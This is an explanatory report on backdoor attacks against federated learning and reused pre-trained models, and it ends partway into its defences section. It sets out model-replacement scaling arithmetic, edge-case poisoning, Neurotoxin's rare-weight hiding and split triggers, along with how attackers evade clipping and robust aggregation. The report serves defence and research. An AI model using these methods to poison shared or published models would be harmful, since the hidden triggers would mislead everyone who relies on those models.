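# Backdoors in federated learning and reused pre-trained models: why users must trust the source of a model they did not train

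## What a backdoor is, and the two ways a model reaches people who did not train it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On every other input the model works normally. A trigger can be a mark on a photograph, an odd phrase in a sentence or a car of a certain colour. The planted behaviour can be a wrong label, an unwanted advertisement or a line of insecure code.

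Backdoors matter most where the people who use a model did not train it. Such a model reaches them through either federated learning or reuse. In federated learning, many phones or organisations each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes. In reuse, a company or a hobbyist trains a model and publishes its weights, which others download and build on. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine every output. Any participant who cheats can harm a federated model, because nobody else watches a participant's local training. A downloaded model can be harmed by its publisher or by anyone who modified the weights before the user downloaded them.

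### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

Suppose a mushroom wholesaler buys a classifier that labels photographed mushrooms edible or poisonous. The wholesaler tests it on 100 photographs that the seller has never seen, and it gets 95 right. Its main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs it classifies correctly, is 95%. But the seller has also trained the model to answer "edible" whenever a small blue dot appears in the corner of the picture, and none of the test photographs has a dot. Someone who knows about the dot adds it to 100 photographs of poisonous mushrooms, and the model labels 98 of them edible. The attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger (here, the dot) for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, is 98%.

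Those two figures describe the same model, and the first puts no limit on the second. Accuracy is an average over the test images. If an honest model and a backdoored one give the same answer to every image without a dot, and no test image has a dot, they get the same accuracy and the same score on any other measure computed from those answers. More test images help very little. If one photograph in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it about 99 times in 100. If the sample does include one, it adds one mistake to the 500 or so that a 95% accurate model makes anyway.

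Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early demonstration on image classifiers, assumed a careful buyer who rejects any model that falls short of a target accuracy on private test data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that attempts to ruin a model's general performance usually show up in the standard metrics. A backdoor is designed to leave those metrics almost unchanged.

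### Adversarial examples and the two kinds of poisoning

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, sometimes too slightly for a human to notice, so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model that nobody sabotaged. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. Someone making an adversarial example looks for a point just across an existing border between regions, while a backdoor attacker moves the border during training, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe it in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*.

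If the trigger is a pattern of pixels, the attacker must interfere with both the training and each input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider this strictly weaker than an adversarial example, which only requires changing the input. They focus on semantic backdoors, where the trigger already occurs in the world, such as a purple car or a racing stripe, so a person who has never heard of the attack can set it off. They imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of physical billboards, while a backdoor would affect every car that runs the model, with no further work.

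The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes backdoor attacks as needing control over both the training data and the test data. That fits stickers and pixel patterns, which an attacker adds to the input, but leaves out semantic backdoors, which respond to features an input may already have. It is safer to define a backdoor more broadly, as behaviour that a trigger activates, regardless of who put the trigger there.

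There are also two ways to insert a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes some of the examples that a model learns from, and someone else trains the model on them with unmodified training code. In model poisoning, the attacker submits crafted weights or updates directly, with or without corrupted data. A classic data poisoner controls a fraction of the data and none of the training. A malicious participant in federated learning has complete control of the training for its own small contribution, and can even edit the resulting update by hand before submitting it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that this can be enough to overwrite the shared model, an attack they named model replacement. The publisher of a pre-trained model controls the data, the training and the final weights.

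### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard method. Their problem was the phone. What people type is the best material for training a keyboard to predict the next word, and it also contains their passwords and private messages. So the text stays on the phone and the model travels. Training proceeds in rounds:

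1. The server, which coordinates the work, picks a random subset of the participants that are available and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, usually for a few passes.
3. Each participant sends back an update, the difference between its trained copy and the model it received.
4. The server averages the updates, with more weight for participants who hold more examples, and adds the result to the global model. The next round starts from there.

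Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that a Japanese-language model for Gboard, Google's keyboard, took 3,000 rounds over 38 days to train on the company's older system, with about 6,500 devices in each round. Of the 35.5 million devices available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, each in a little over two rounds on average.

Federated learning has to cope with differences in participants' data. People write in different styles, from slang to formal email, and some type much more than others. McMahan and colleagues point out that timing varies too, because speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different hours. Honest updates therefore point in many directions. Local models tend to overfit their small datasets and drift away from the global model, and averaging smooths this out. This variation makes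 saboteurs harder to detect, because a strange update may come from an honest participant with unusual habits.

### Why the server may not see single updates

An update reveals less than the raw data, but it can still reveal a lot. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. Many language models have at least one weight for each word in the vocabulary, and that weight changes only if the word occurs in the training text. Anyone who reads an update to such a model can therefore list the words the user has recently typed.

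But the server needs only the total. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives it the total and nothing else. In the basic version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three participants hold 12, 30 and 5, and all sums wrap around at 100. The first and second agree on 61, the first and third on 18, and the second and third on 45.

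| Participant | Own value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | + 61 + 18 | 91 |
| Second | 30 | − 61 + 45 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | − 18 − 45 | 42 (−58, wrapped around) |

The server adds 91, 14 and 42 to get 147, then drops the hundred. This leaves 47, the correct total of 12, 30 and 5, although each number the server received looks random. A real update contains one such value for every weight. Some phones lose their connection, which would leave uncancelled masks in the sum. Participants therefore give one another encrypted fragments of their masks, so that the server can remove the masks left by phones that drop out. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates the loss of up to a third of the users.

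In their security analysis, they assume that all users follow the protocol honestly and examine what a prying server could learn. The protocol protects participants from the server, but it does not protect the global model from a participant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it helps the attacker, because the server cannot detect an anomalous update or trace it to its sender.

### Who uses federated learning now

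Phones remain the best-known case of federated learning. Besides Gboard, Daly and colleagues list Apple's Siri and its QuickType keyboard among the products with federated models. Much of the newer activity links institutions. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains why medicine is an obvious candidate, since patients' records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly opened TuneLab, in which selected biotechnology firms run Lilly's models on their own machines, fine-tune them and return only the updates (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*). TuneLab combines both routes, because a partner starts from weights that Lilly trained and Lilly takes in changes that it did not make. In Turkey a credit bureau and Koç University have agreed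 to develop fraud-detection models with five banks, according to Habertürk's *Kredi başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zeka iş birliği*, but the project is still a plan.

The largest models are in government laboratories. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pilots to Production* that three US nuclear-security laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) have moved their federated system onto classified machines and trained models on proprietary data there. A separate project fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights across four supercomputers. Federations like these have a handful of known members and use certificates and access rules to control who may connect. Evidence about them may not apply to a keyboard federation, which has millions of anonymous phones, any of which might carry malware, and the reverse is also true.

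Google has meanwhile changed the design for some of its Gboard models. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. The server trains on this data inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the machine's operator cannot look into and that let outsiders verify which program is running. Outside auditors can read the permitted programs, which are listed in a public log. Under the old system, device owners could inspect the software on their phones with considerable effort, but they could not verify what the server did. Because participants no longer compute updates, they cannot craft malicious ones by hand, which prevents the most direct form of model poisoning. They can still upload poisoned text, however, and the operator cannot read the uploads to look for it. The system also depends on the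 security of the chips, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known limitations, and so far the models are small, with up to 10 million weights.

### Pre-trained models and the chain of reuse

Training a large model from scratch costs too much for most people who want one, so they adapt a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a very large, general body of data. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a particular use, such as answering questions about tax law. Training an adapter costs even less, because the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. One widely used kind of adapter corrects a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights using two smaller grids of 4,096 by 8, so the developer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. People share adapters separately from the models they modify, and a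 user needs both.

Most of this exchange takes place on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models. The biggest is Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there and traced large family trees, in which one base model has many fine-tuned descendants, some with descendants of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original. In such a chain, one company might pre-train a model, a second fine-tune it on medical text, a third add an adapter for radiology reports and a fourth put the result into hospital software. The hospital would have a contract with the fourth company but might never have heard of the other three, any of which could have planted a backdoor.

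The download consists of the weights, a description of the architecture, some supporting files and usually a model card, a page of documentation that the uploader writes. It rarely includes the training data, the training code or the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the examples). Without the seeds, even someone who had the data and the code could not expect to rerun the training and get the same weights. Vassilev and colleagues also cite an attack that works by manipulating the randomness in training.

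Documentation fills little of the gap. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. That figure counts every model equally, including many that hardly anyone uses, but Vassilev and colleagues write that few developers of large foundation models publish key details of their data sources either. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, model cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text as models are derived from earlier ones. Even when a card names a dataset, users have to take the uploader's word for it.

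Open-weight models are harder to check for backdoors than open-source software. A weight backdoor is stored in the model's numbers, so a programmer cannot find it by looking for a line of code that grants a stranger access. Scanners can find malicious code in the files that accompany a model, which is a real and separate danger, but they do not interpret the weights.

### Who can see what

The table covers the usual case for each route: federated learning in which participants send updates, and an open-weight model with no published training record.

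| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Participant (federated) | Its own data and training; each global model it receives | Other participants' data and updates; usually, what the server runs |
| Server (federated) | Every global model; each update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Participants' data and how they trained |
| Publisher (reuse) | Data, code, seeds and weights for its own stage of training | Earlier stages, if it started from someone else's model |
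| Hub (reuse) | The uploaded files, the model card and the uploader's account | How anyone trained the model |
| Downstream developer (reuse) | The weights and architecture; its own fine-tuning | Usually the data, code and seeds of every earlier stage |
| End user (both routes) | The outputs for whatever inputs the user tries | Usually the weights; all of the training |

An end user can look for a backdoor by trying inputs and checking the answers. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 4,000 years. The user would also have to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy with a mislabelled mushroom but much harder with a subtly insecure line of code. A developer who holds the weights can search more cleverly, but normally has no clean copy of the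 model to compare them with.

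## Laboratory attacks on federated training: how one participant can install a backdoor

Research on federated backdoors began with an experiment that Bagdasaryan and colleagues circulated in 2018 and published in 2020. Their attacker fully controls one or a few participants but cannot change how the server averages the participants' models or how anyone else trains. The backdoor has to leave accuracy on the main task intact and keep working for many rounds after the attack.

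Data poisoning alone is a weak attack on federated learning. The server averages the poisoned model with many from honest participants, which dilutes the backdoor, and later rounds of honest training soon remove what is left. To install a backdoor this way, an attacker would need the server to select their devices often, and even then the backdoor would build up slowly.

### How one update can replace the global model

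Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way around the dilution, starting from the averaging rule itself. Write G(t) for the global model at round t and L for a participant's model after local training. There are n participants in all, and the server selects m of them for the round. The next global model is

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × (sum of the m updates L − G(t))

The server chooses η, the global learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in each round. If η equals n/m, the new global model is the average of the m local models. A smaller η gives a shorter step in the same direction.

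Now suppose one of the m participants is malicious and wants the next global model to be X, which contains a backdoor. Call the sum of the honest updates H and the attacker's update A. The attacker needs

X = G(t) + (η/n) × (H + A)

Solving for A gives

A = (n/η) × (X − G(t)) − H

The attacker cannot see H. But once the global model is close to convergence, so that more training hardly improves it, the honest updates point in different directions and nearly cancel. The attacker can therefore ignore H and submit (n/η) × (X − G(t)), which is the desired change multiplied by n/η. The averaging rule then gives a new global model of X + (η/n) × H, which differs from X only by the small step that the honest participants would have caused anyway.

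Suppose n = 100 and η = 1, so the multiplier is 100, and the attacker wants to change one weight in the global model from 0.50 to 0.53. An unscaled update of 0.03 would move the weight only to 0.5003, because the server divides updates by 100. The attacker therefore multiplies the update by 100 to get 3.00 and submits a local value of 3.50. The server divides the 3.00 by 100 and adds the resulting 0.03 to get 0.53. If the nine honest updates in the round add up to 0.02, the weight ends at 0.5302 instead. The attacker applies the same scaling to every weight in the model at once.

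An attacker who does not know n and η can raise the multiplier from round to round and check each new global model for the backdoor. A multiplier below n/η moves the global model only part of the way to X, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this was often enough to install the backdoor.

If the server simply averages the local models, n/η equals m, the number of participants in the round. The Japanese Gboard model described earlier had about 6,500 phones in each round. Replacing a model like that in one step would take an update about 6,500 times as large as the change the attacker wants.

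### What one malicious round achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. The first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 simulated participants and selected 10 participants per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. The collection has only 30, 21 and 12 such pictures, respectively, and the researchers made sure no honest participant had any of them.

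The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Each of 83,293 users counted as one participant and had 247 posts on average, and 100 participants took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

In the main test, the server selected one malicious participant in one round and only honest participants for the next 95. Right after the malicious round, the attack success rate was close to 100% on both tasks, and main-task accuracy had not changed. Data poisoning in the same single round failed to introduce the backdoor. One update could carry ten different word-prediction backdoors, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%. The planted completions were far more reliable than the model's predictions on ordinary text, where it gets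 the next word right only about one time in five.

The image test was narrow. The researchers held back three pictures for each trigger and made 1,000 test images by randomly rotating and cropping them. A score near 100% shows that the backdoor works on altered copies of three photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor works on green cars in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also varied how many participants the attacker controlled, and averaged the attack's success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling one participant (1%) did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%. On Reddit, model replacement needed about 8 of the 80,000 participants (0.01%) to reach an average success rate of 50%. The server selects 100 participants per round, so it should select one of the attacker's 8 about once in 100 rounds, and the average depends heavily on how early that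 happens.

The paper gives two figures for how many participants data poisoning needs on the Reddit task to match model replacement with 8. The introduction gives 400 of 80,000 participants, or 0.5%, while the results section gives 2.5%, which would be 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer participants.

### Why nobody has to alter the input

A semantic backdoor is triggered by a real feature of the scene. For example, the attacker can train the model on ordinary photographs of green cars labelled "bird", so that it learns to connect green cars with that answer. Any later photograph of a green car can then trigger the backdoor. An attacker who wants to control when this happens can choose a feature that rarely occurs by chance, such as a special hat.

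For comparison, the researchers also planted a pixel pattern like the one Gu and colleagues used. Model replacement worked here too, but data poisoning left the success rate at 10%, the share of birds in the dataset. For the semantic backdoors, 640 ordinary images were enough to train the model properly, but the attacker needed 20,000 for the pixel pattern, because with fewer the model labelled most inputs as birds.

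### Why backdoors fade

Federated training often continues after the operator has put a model into use, and every honest round changes some of the weights that hold the backdoor. How quickly the backdoor fades depends partly on when the attacker planted it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the sentence about pasta at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds, and backdoors planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time. In the early rounds, a model is still learning patterns common to everyone's data, such as frequent words, so honest updates are similar and add up to a large change that soon overwrites the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect the habits of individual users and largely cancel out.

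Backdoors also fade sooner when honest participants' data resemble the trigger. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, and the researchers suspect this is because honest participants' pictures were more like the green cars. Backdoors triggered by common sentence openings faded faster than those triggered by unusual ones, although even a fairly poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. This is partly because about 94% of the word predictor's weights are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one word, and participants change a word's embedding only if the word occurs in their own text. Users who never mention Astoria leave its embedding as the attacker set it.

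On CIFAR-10 the backdoor's success rate dropped after the attack and then recovered. The attacker had trained in small steps to stay close to the current global model, and most models close to it do not contain the backdoor. Honest participants took larger steps, which at first moved the global model away from the attacker's version. But the attack had already shifted the global model towards the backdoor, and further training usually brought it back to a model that contained the backdoor.

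The CIFAR-10 settings probably helped the backdoor last. With n = 100, η = 1 and 10 participants per round, the server moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models. The attacker scaled up its update to compensate, but honest participants did not, so each honest round undid less of the attack than it would have under plain averaging.

### Choosing inputs that honest participants do not have

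A server that can see an update multiplied by 100 can easily spot it, and a cap on the size of updates would shrink it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes how an attacker can adapt to a cap M. An attacker who multiplies an update by β keeps the unscaled update below M/β, so that the scaled update stays within the cap.

Scaling can also damage the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even an excessive multiplier left main-task accuracy intact. But *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how differences in participants' data affect such attacks, found that multiplying the weights by 5 and by 10 lowered accuracy and raised attack success only slightly. In *DBA* (2020), Xie, Huang and colleagues used a multiplier of 110 on a dataset with 200 classes, and accuracy fell to 2.75% in the round of the attack, which an operator would notice.

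Later attackers therefore looked for backdoors that could build up from updates of normal size. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) used "edge cases", inputs that honest participants almost never have. They define a set of edge cases as inputs that each have a probability of at most p among ordinary inputs, where p is small but greater than zero. They exclude zero because inputs that never occur in ordinary data are easier to detect.

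Researchers attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by collecting photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelling them "truck". CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of aeroplanes, but none of Southwest's. For a model that reads handwritten digits, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labelled them as ones. For a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, they labelled tweets praising the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

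Honest participants have no such examples, so their updates do little to correct the model's behaviour on them. Even plain data poisoning, which had failed for Bagdasaryan and colleagues, now worked. Only 0.5 to 1% of the participants had to be malicious. The backdoor was weak if the poisoned data contained too few edge cases or only edge cases. The attacks worked well when edge cases made up more than half of the data but not all of it.

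Attackers who also control the training can use projected gradient descent to keep any single update from being unusually large. They train for a while, move the weights back to the nearest point within a fixed distance of the global model, and repeat. The backdoor builds up over several rounds. In the tests, it did so even when the attacker rarely took part, as long as training ran long enough.

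Wang and colleagues checked their explanation by giving honest participants some of the edge cases with the correct labels. On all five of their tasks, the attack became weaker as the honest participants' share of the edge cases grew, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor, but they were also less accurate at the main task.

An edge-case backdoor rarely has any effect, because few inputs trigger it. Wang and colleagues worry about the people it does affect, who may be a small group whose clothes, handwriting or way of speaking seldom appear in the data. A drop in accuracy for so few people hardly changes the model's average accuracy.

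### Hiding the backdoor in weights that rarely change

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, looked for rarely updated weights instead of rare inputs. To explain why a backdoor fades after the attacker leaves, they consider a simple case in which the attacker has raised a single weight. Any later honest update may lower it again. If the model needs that weight for its main task, this can happen in every round, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive with each round. The attacker should therefore change weights that honest participants seldom update.

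Such weights are easy to find, because a small fraction of the weights usually accounts for most of the change in an honest update. The attacker goes through three steps:

1. Look at how the global model changed in the previous round, and take this as a forecast of the next honest update.
2. Mark the weights that changed most, for instance the top 1%.
3. Train on the poisoned data, but cancel any change to a marked weight.

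Zhang and colleagues added a single line of code to an existing attack and tested it mainly on Reddit word prediction, with 8,000 participants, 10 of whom took part in each round. During the attack, one of the 10 was malicious. The attacker left after at least 40 such rounds, and the researchers then counted how many rounds the attack success rate stayed above 50%. In their headline comparison, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds with the extra line and 11 without it.

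The modified backdoor also lasted much longer when the trigger was a single common word. Typing a word for a skin colour led the model to suggest the rest of a racist sentence. Ordinary users type such words all the time, so their updates erased the standard backdoor within 32 rounds, while the modified version lasted 122. With 100 participants per round, the figures were 56 and 154 rounds, although only one in 2,000 updates was malicious. In most of the experiments, the change made the backdoor last two to five times as long.

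These lifespans are short in calendar time for a large federation. The Japanese Gboard model trained at about 79 rounds a day, a pace at which 122 rounds would take about a day and a half. The comparison is rough, since each Gboard round averaged thousands of phones rather than ten. Still, a backdoor that lasted about this long would matter mainly if the attacker could keep renewing it, or if the operator happened to release a version of the model soon after the attack.

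### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

Xie and colleagues instead divided the trigger among several malicious participants. In their image experiments, the trigger is four short bars near the top left corner, and each of four participants adds only one bar to its training pictures. No participant's data contains the complete pattern, yet the global model responds to it more strongly than to any single bar.

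One of their tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The four attackers submitted scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and for comparison a lone attacker with the complete trigger submitted one in round 18. After 50 more rounds, the split trigger still had a success rate of 89%, compared with 21% for the lone attacker. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger makes a backdoor more persistent and stealthier. Many later attacks built on the idea, and researchers often test new defences against this attack.

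But Xie and colleagues compared four malicious updates with one, because they had matched the number of altered pixels but not the number of attackers. Lian, Zeng and Wang examined this in *SoK* in November 2026. They coded 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that had given the same attackers first the split trigger and then the complete one. So they made the comparison themselves, in 875 paired training runs. The main arrangements were one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers with the complete trigger, and four attackers with a quarter of it each. Some runs had 14 attackers.

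Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and complete versions had the same opportunity to tune their training. On some small networks, with settings chosen for the complete trigger, the split version often failed to install the backdoor, and its success rate was up to 56.1 points lower. It caught up when the attackers trained for longer.

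Lian and colleagues also repeated the original set-up on CIFAR-10, with scaled updates in single rounds, and measured what remained after 100 honest rounds:

| Attack | Success rate compared with one attacker who submits one malicious update |
|---|---|
| Four attackers, a quarter of the trigger each | 8.5 points higher |
| Four attackers, the complete trigger each | 22.8 points higher |
| One attacker, the complete trigger, four malicious updates | Within 6.1 points of four attackers with the complete trigger |

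The 8.5-point difference reproduces the advantage Xie and colleagues reported. The other results indicate that this advantage came from submitting four malicious updates, since four attackers using the complete trigger did even better.

Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. With one bar in each corner of the image, the split trigger worked better than the complete one on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, and its lead grew after the attackers left. Xie and colleagues had found that corner pieces worked badly, and suspected they were too far apart for the network to recognize as one pattern. The results may differ because Xie and colleagues used scaled updates, while Lian and colleagues used repeated updates of normal size.

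Training on pieces of the trigger also changes what the model learns. In the main experiment, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A split attack therefore leaves several triggers that work on their own, and a defender who tests only the complete pattern does not measure all of them.

Lian and colleagues ran each configuration only five times, and they added many of the supplementary tests, including those with corner pieces, after seeing the main results. All their triggers were patches on images. They also tried their own version of Neurotoxin, which did worse than an ordinary single attacker, but they caution that it may not match the tuned original.

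### From simulated participants to real ones

All these attacks were simulated. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their participants one after another on a single server, with no real phones or institutions. Their central finding, that one large enough update can replace the global model if nothing limits it, does not depend on the simulation because it follows from the averaging rule. The percentages and lifespans, however, reflect choices the researchers made for the simulation.

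One such choice is when the attacker takes part. In their tests with repeated attacks, Xie and colleagues put all the malicious participants into every round. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker one in ten of the places in a round. A real attacker has to wait for the server to select it. In the Gboard run, each contributing phone took part in a little over two rounds on average. One in ten of the places in a single round would have meant 650 phones, a share that an attacker with a handful of phones could not realistically get.

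Honest data are just as hard to simulate. For the image tests, researchers create participants by dividing one collection of pictures according to a random formula. How fast a backdoor fades depends on how many honest participants have data resembling the trigger, and researchers cannot tell from a divided collection how many people in a real federation have photographed a green car. The Reddit experiments use more realistic data, because each participant's text comes from one real person. Evidence about persistence is also thin, since 12 of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues coded did not report any period of purely honest training after the attack.

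Most image experiments use artificial patches as triggers. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) instead used an image-editing model to add realistic sunglasses to faces, and trained a hair-colour classifier to misclassify faces wearing them. They did the same with stop signs, using a small blue symbol above the sign as the trigger. Both backdoors had high success rates, even against several defences, and the researchers argue that testing only with patches can make a federation look safer than it is. But their attacker controlled 10 to 20% of the participants, far more than anyone is likely to control in a keyboard federation.

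Results may also not carry over from one network to another. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, planted triggers made of fractal patterns, which repeat at several scales. These triggers worked even with little poisoned data in networks whose layers have several parallel connections, but were much less effective in other designs. The CIFAR-10 network in the first experiment had 2.7 million weights and the Reddit model had 10 million, far fewer than the seven billion in the language model that US laboratories have fine-tuned.

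A single attacker makes up a larger share of the participants in small simulations and federations of institutions than in federations of phones. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants and probably takes part in every round.

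## Laboratory tests of federated defences, and how far they match real deployments

Most defences against federated backdoors change the last step of a training round, when the server averages the updates. The server can shrink large updates, replace the average with a statistic that extreme values barely affect, discard unusual updates, add noise, or train several models and take a vote among them. Nearly all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from simulations, most of which have a far larger share of attackers than a network of phones is likely to have.

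### Clipping large updates

Model replacement works because an attacker can make an update as large as it likes. Clipping limits that size. The server measures the size of each update by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If the norm exceeds a set bound M, the server multiplies the update by M divided by the norm. With a bound of 15, an update of norm 60 shrinks to a quarter of its size.

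In the earlier example, the attacker wanted to move one weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and submitted an update of 3.0, which the server divided by 100. Suppose the server now clips that update to 0.2. The weight then moves by only 0.002 each time the server selects the attacker, who would need 15 selections to move it by 0.03. If the server picks 10 of 100 participants per round, it selects any one attacker about once in ten rounds, so 15 selections would take about 150 rounds. Honest participants could push the weight back in any of those rounds.

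The bound cannot be too tight, because it also shrinks honest updates. Attackers can therefore still choose backdoors that need only small changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the norm of the scaled update that planted various sentences in their word predictor. Completing "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required a norm of 53.3. The much more common word "amazing" required 37.3, and the rarer "palatable" required 89.5. When they replaced "is" in the trigger with the less common "tastes", the norm for "delicious" fell to 26.7.

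Other attacks exploit the same gap. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a backdoor in text models that changes only the embeddings of rare words. The researchers set the clipping bound as an operator would, at a level that did not hurt ordinary accuracy. Clipping disturbed the backdoor slightly during training, but the final backdoor was nearly as strong as without clipping. Tighter bounds weakened it but also lowered ordinary accuracy. *FTA* (2023) presents an image attack with flexible triggers. On three image datasets, clipping undermined earlier attacks but had much less effect on this one, because the new attack needed a much smaller update.

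### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose five participants propose changes of −0.02, 0.00, 0.01, 0.03 and 3.00 to the same weight. The average is 0.604, almost all of it due to the last participant. The median, or middle value, is 0.01. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 0.013. The server calculates the median or trimmed mean separately for every weight.

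When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with a median-based rule and no attackers, its accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%. This is partly because the median change to a word's embedding is zero if fewer than half the participants in a round use that word. The rule can block a backdoor in a rare word, but it also keeps the model from learning rare words.

The loss of accuracy is smaller on some tasks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the trimmed mean and clipping matched it, and the median reached 84.2%.

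### Krum

Krum keeps one participant's model from each round and discards the others. For each model, the server adds up the distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants who submit models and f is the number of attackers the server wants to tolerate. With ten participants and two expected attackers, that means six neighbours. The model with the lowest total becomes the next global model.

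Krum lowers the model's accuracy by discarding so many honest clients' updates. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, its accuracy was 46.9%, while Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the most central updates, reached 86.2%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. Honest models scatter widely around the current global model, so a model close to the global one tends to have the lowest total distance. An attacker can train a backdoored model that stays close and submit it from every device it controls. The attacker does not need to scale up the model's changes, because the server picks one model instead of averaging them all. In a test with 1,000 participants in a single round, Krum was likely to choose the backdoored model even when only a tiny fraction of participants were attackers.

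### Sudden and gradual attacks

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested these rules under one set of conditions, with 10% of participants malicious. The CIFAR-10 federation had 100 participants, 10 of whom took part in each round. The other image federation, FEMNIST, had 3,550 participants, each with one real person's handwriting, and 30 took part in each round. The server gave every update equal weight so that attackers could not gain influence by exaggerating how much data they held.

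In the sudden attack, the malicious participants submitted scaled updates in a single round. In the gradual attack, they trained on poisoned data whenever the server selected them during a 300-round window. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. For the gradual attacks, these are averages over the last 30 rounds of the window.

| Aggregation rule | Sudden, pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | Gradual, pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | Gradual, pixel trigger, FEMNIST | Gradual, edge cases, FEMNIST |
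|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 65.2 | 91.6 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 48.9 | 66.9 | 93.8 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 26.4 | 88.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 93.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 96.5 |

Clipping stopped the sudden attack completely but did little against the gradual ones. Trimming also did little against gradual attacks, because it drops extreme updates and a gradual attacker's updates are not extreme. Krum did well against gradual pixel triggers but failed against the sudden attack on CIFAR-10, where the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another. None of the five rules brought the success rate of the edge-case attack on handwriting below 88%.

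Another rule, robust learning rate, reverses the direction of updates it classifies as malicious. It cut the edge-case attack's success rate to 0.0% on FEMNIST and 2.8% on CIFAR-10 by the end of the window. But on CIFAR-10 the rate had reached 100% at some point in the run, so users who received the model then would have had a working backdoor.

### Filters that look for outliers

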